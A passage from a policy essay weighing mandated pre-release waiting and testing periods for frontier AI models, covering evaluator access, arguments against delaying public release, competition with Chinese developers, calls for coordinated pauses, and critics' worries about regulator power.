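A legal minimum for testing time can become the usual amount. A company that would have tested for eight weeks may stop after four if the law requires only four. Drug approvals cluster around the FDA's deadlines, which shows how strongly an official date can affect when decisions are made. For outside evaluators, this risk is small at present because some get only a few days, and most would probably welcome exactly 20 business days from every developer.

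A waiting period can also go unused. A developer with no tests ready will learn little from a 60-day wait, and its engineers may spend the time on the next product. Anthropic's exemption for safety research helps because it lets people study the model during the wait. A law could go further and require the developer to give evaluators access from the first day.

AI Futures Notes argues that delaying a model's release also harms the public, because people outside the company need access to strong models to defend themselves against attacks, study the models' faults and understand how quickly AI is advancing. If a company uses a model for months before anyone else can, it also gains power over everyone else. The post therefore opposes delaying public release unless the developer also slows its internal use, and it suggests that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

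This is a serious argument against rules that cover only public release, such as the American AI Security Act, but a weaker one against waiting periods for research. The post favors a policy under which companies would release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for that research. It also concedes that delay probably reduces the short-term risk of misuse, and its author is "far from confident" that the existing rules do more harm than good. The case for delay is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for one that writes code unusually well.

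Competitors may not wait. Amodei himself says leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed a company's next model by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but a company that waited alone would still risk falling behind.

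Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said that companies shouldn't have to act alone, though they emphasised different solutions. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow down that all the leading developers would follow and others could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI said the same week that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An American law would make all American rivals wait, but not developers in China. To deal with Chinese competition, the United States would need an agreement with China's government or a lead long enough to use some of it for testing.

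Some critics worry more about the regulator's power than about the delay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but did not discuss how to control the officials who could stop it. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker. He also expected large companies to write the rules in their own favour, since they can afford the lawyers.

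His objection applies most to Amodei's proposal if an agency could extend the wait repeatedly without giving reasons. It applies less to the American AI Security Act, because the NSA couldn't hold back a model indefinitely by leaving its review unfinished. However, the clause that protects developers from a slow or hostile agency would also allow a dangerous model to be released if an honest agency ran out of time. Congress could reduce that danger by allowing a further extension, but only if the NSA identified a specific fault and explained to a court why it needed more time.
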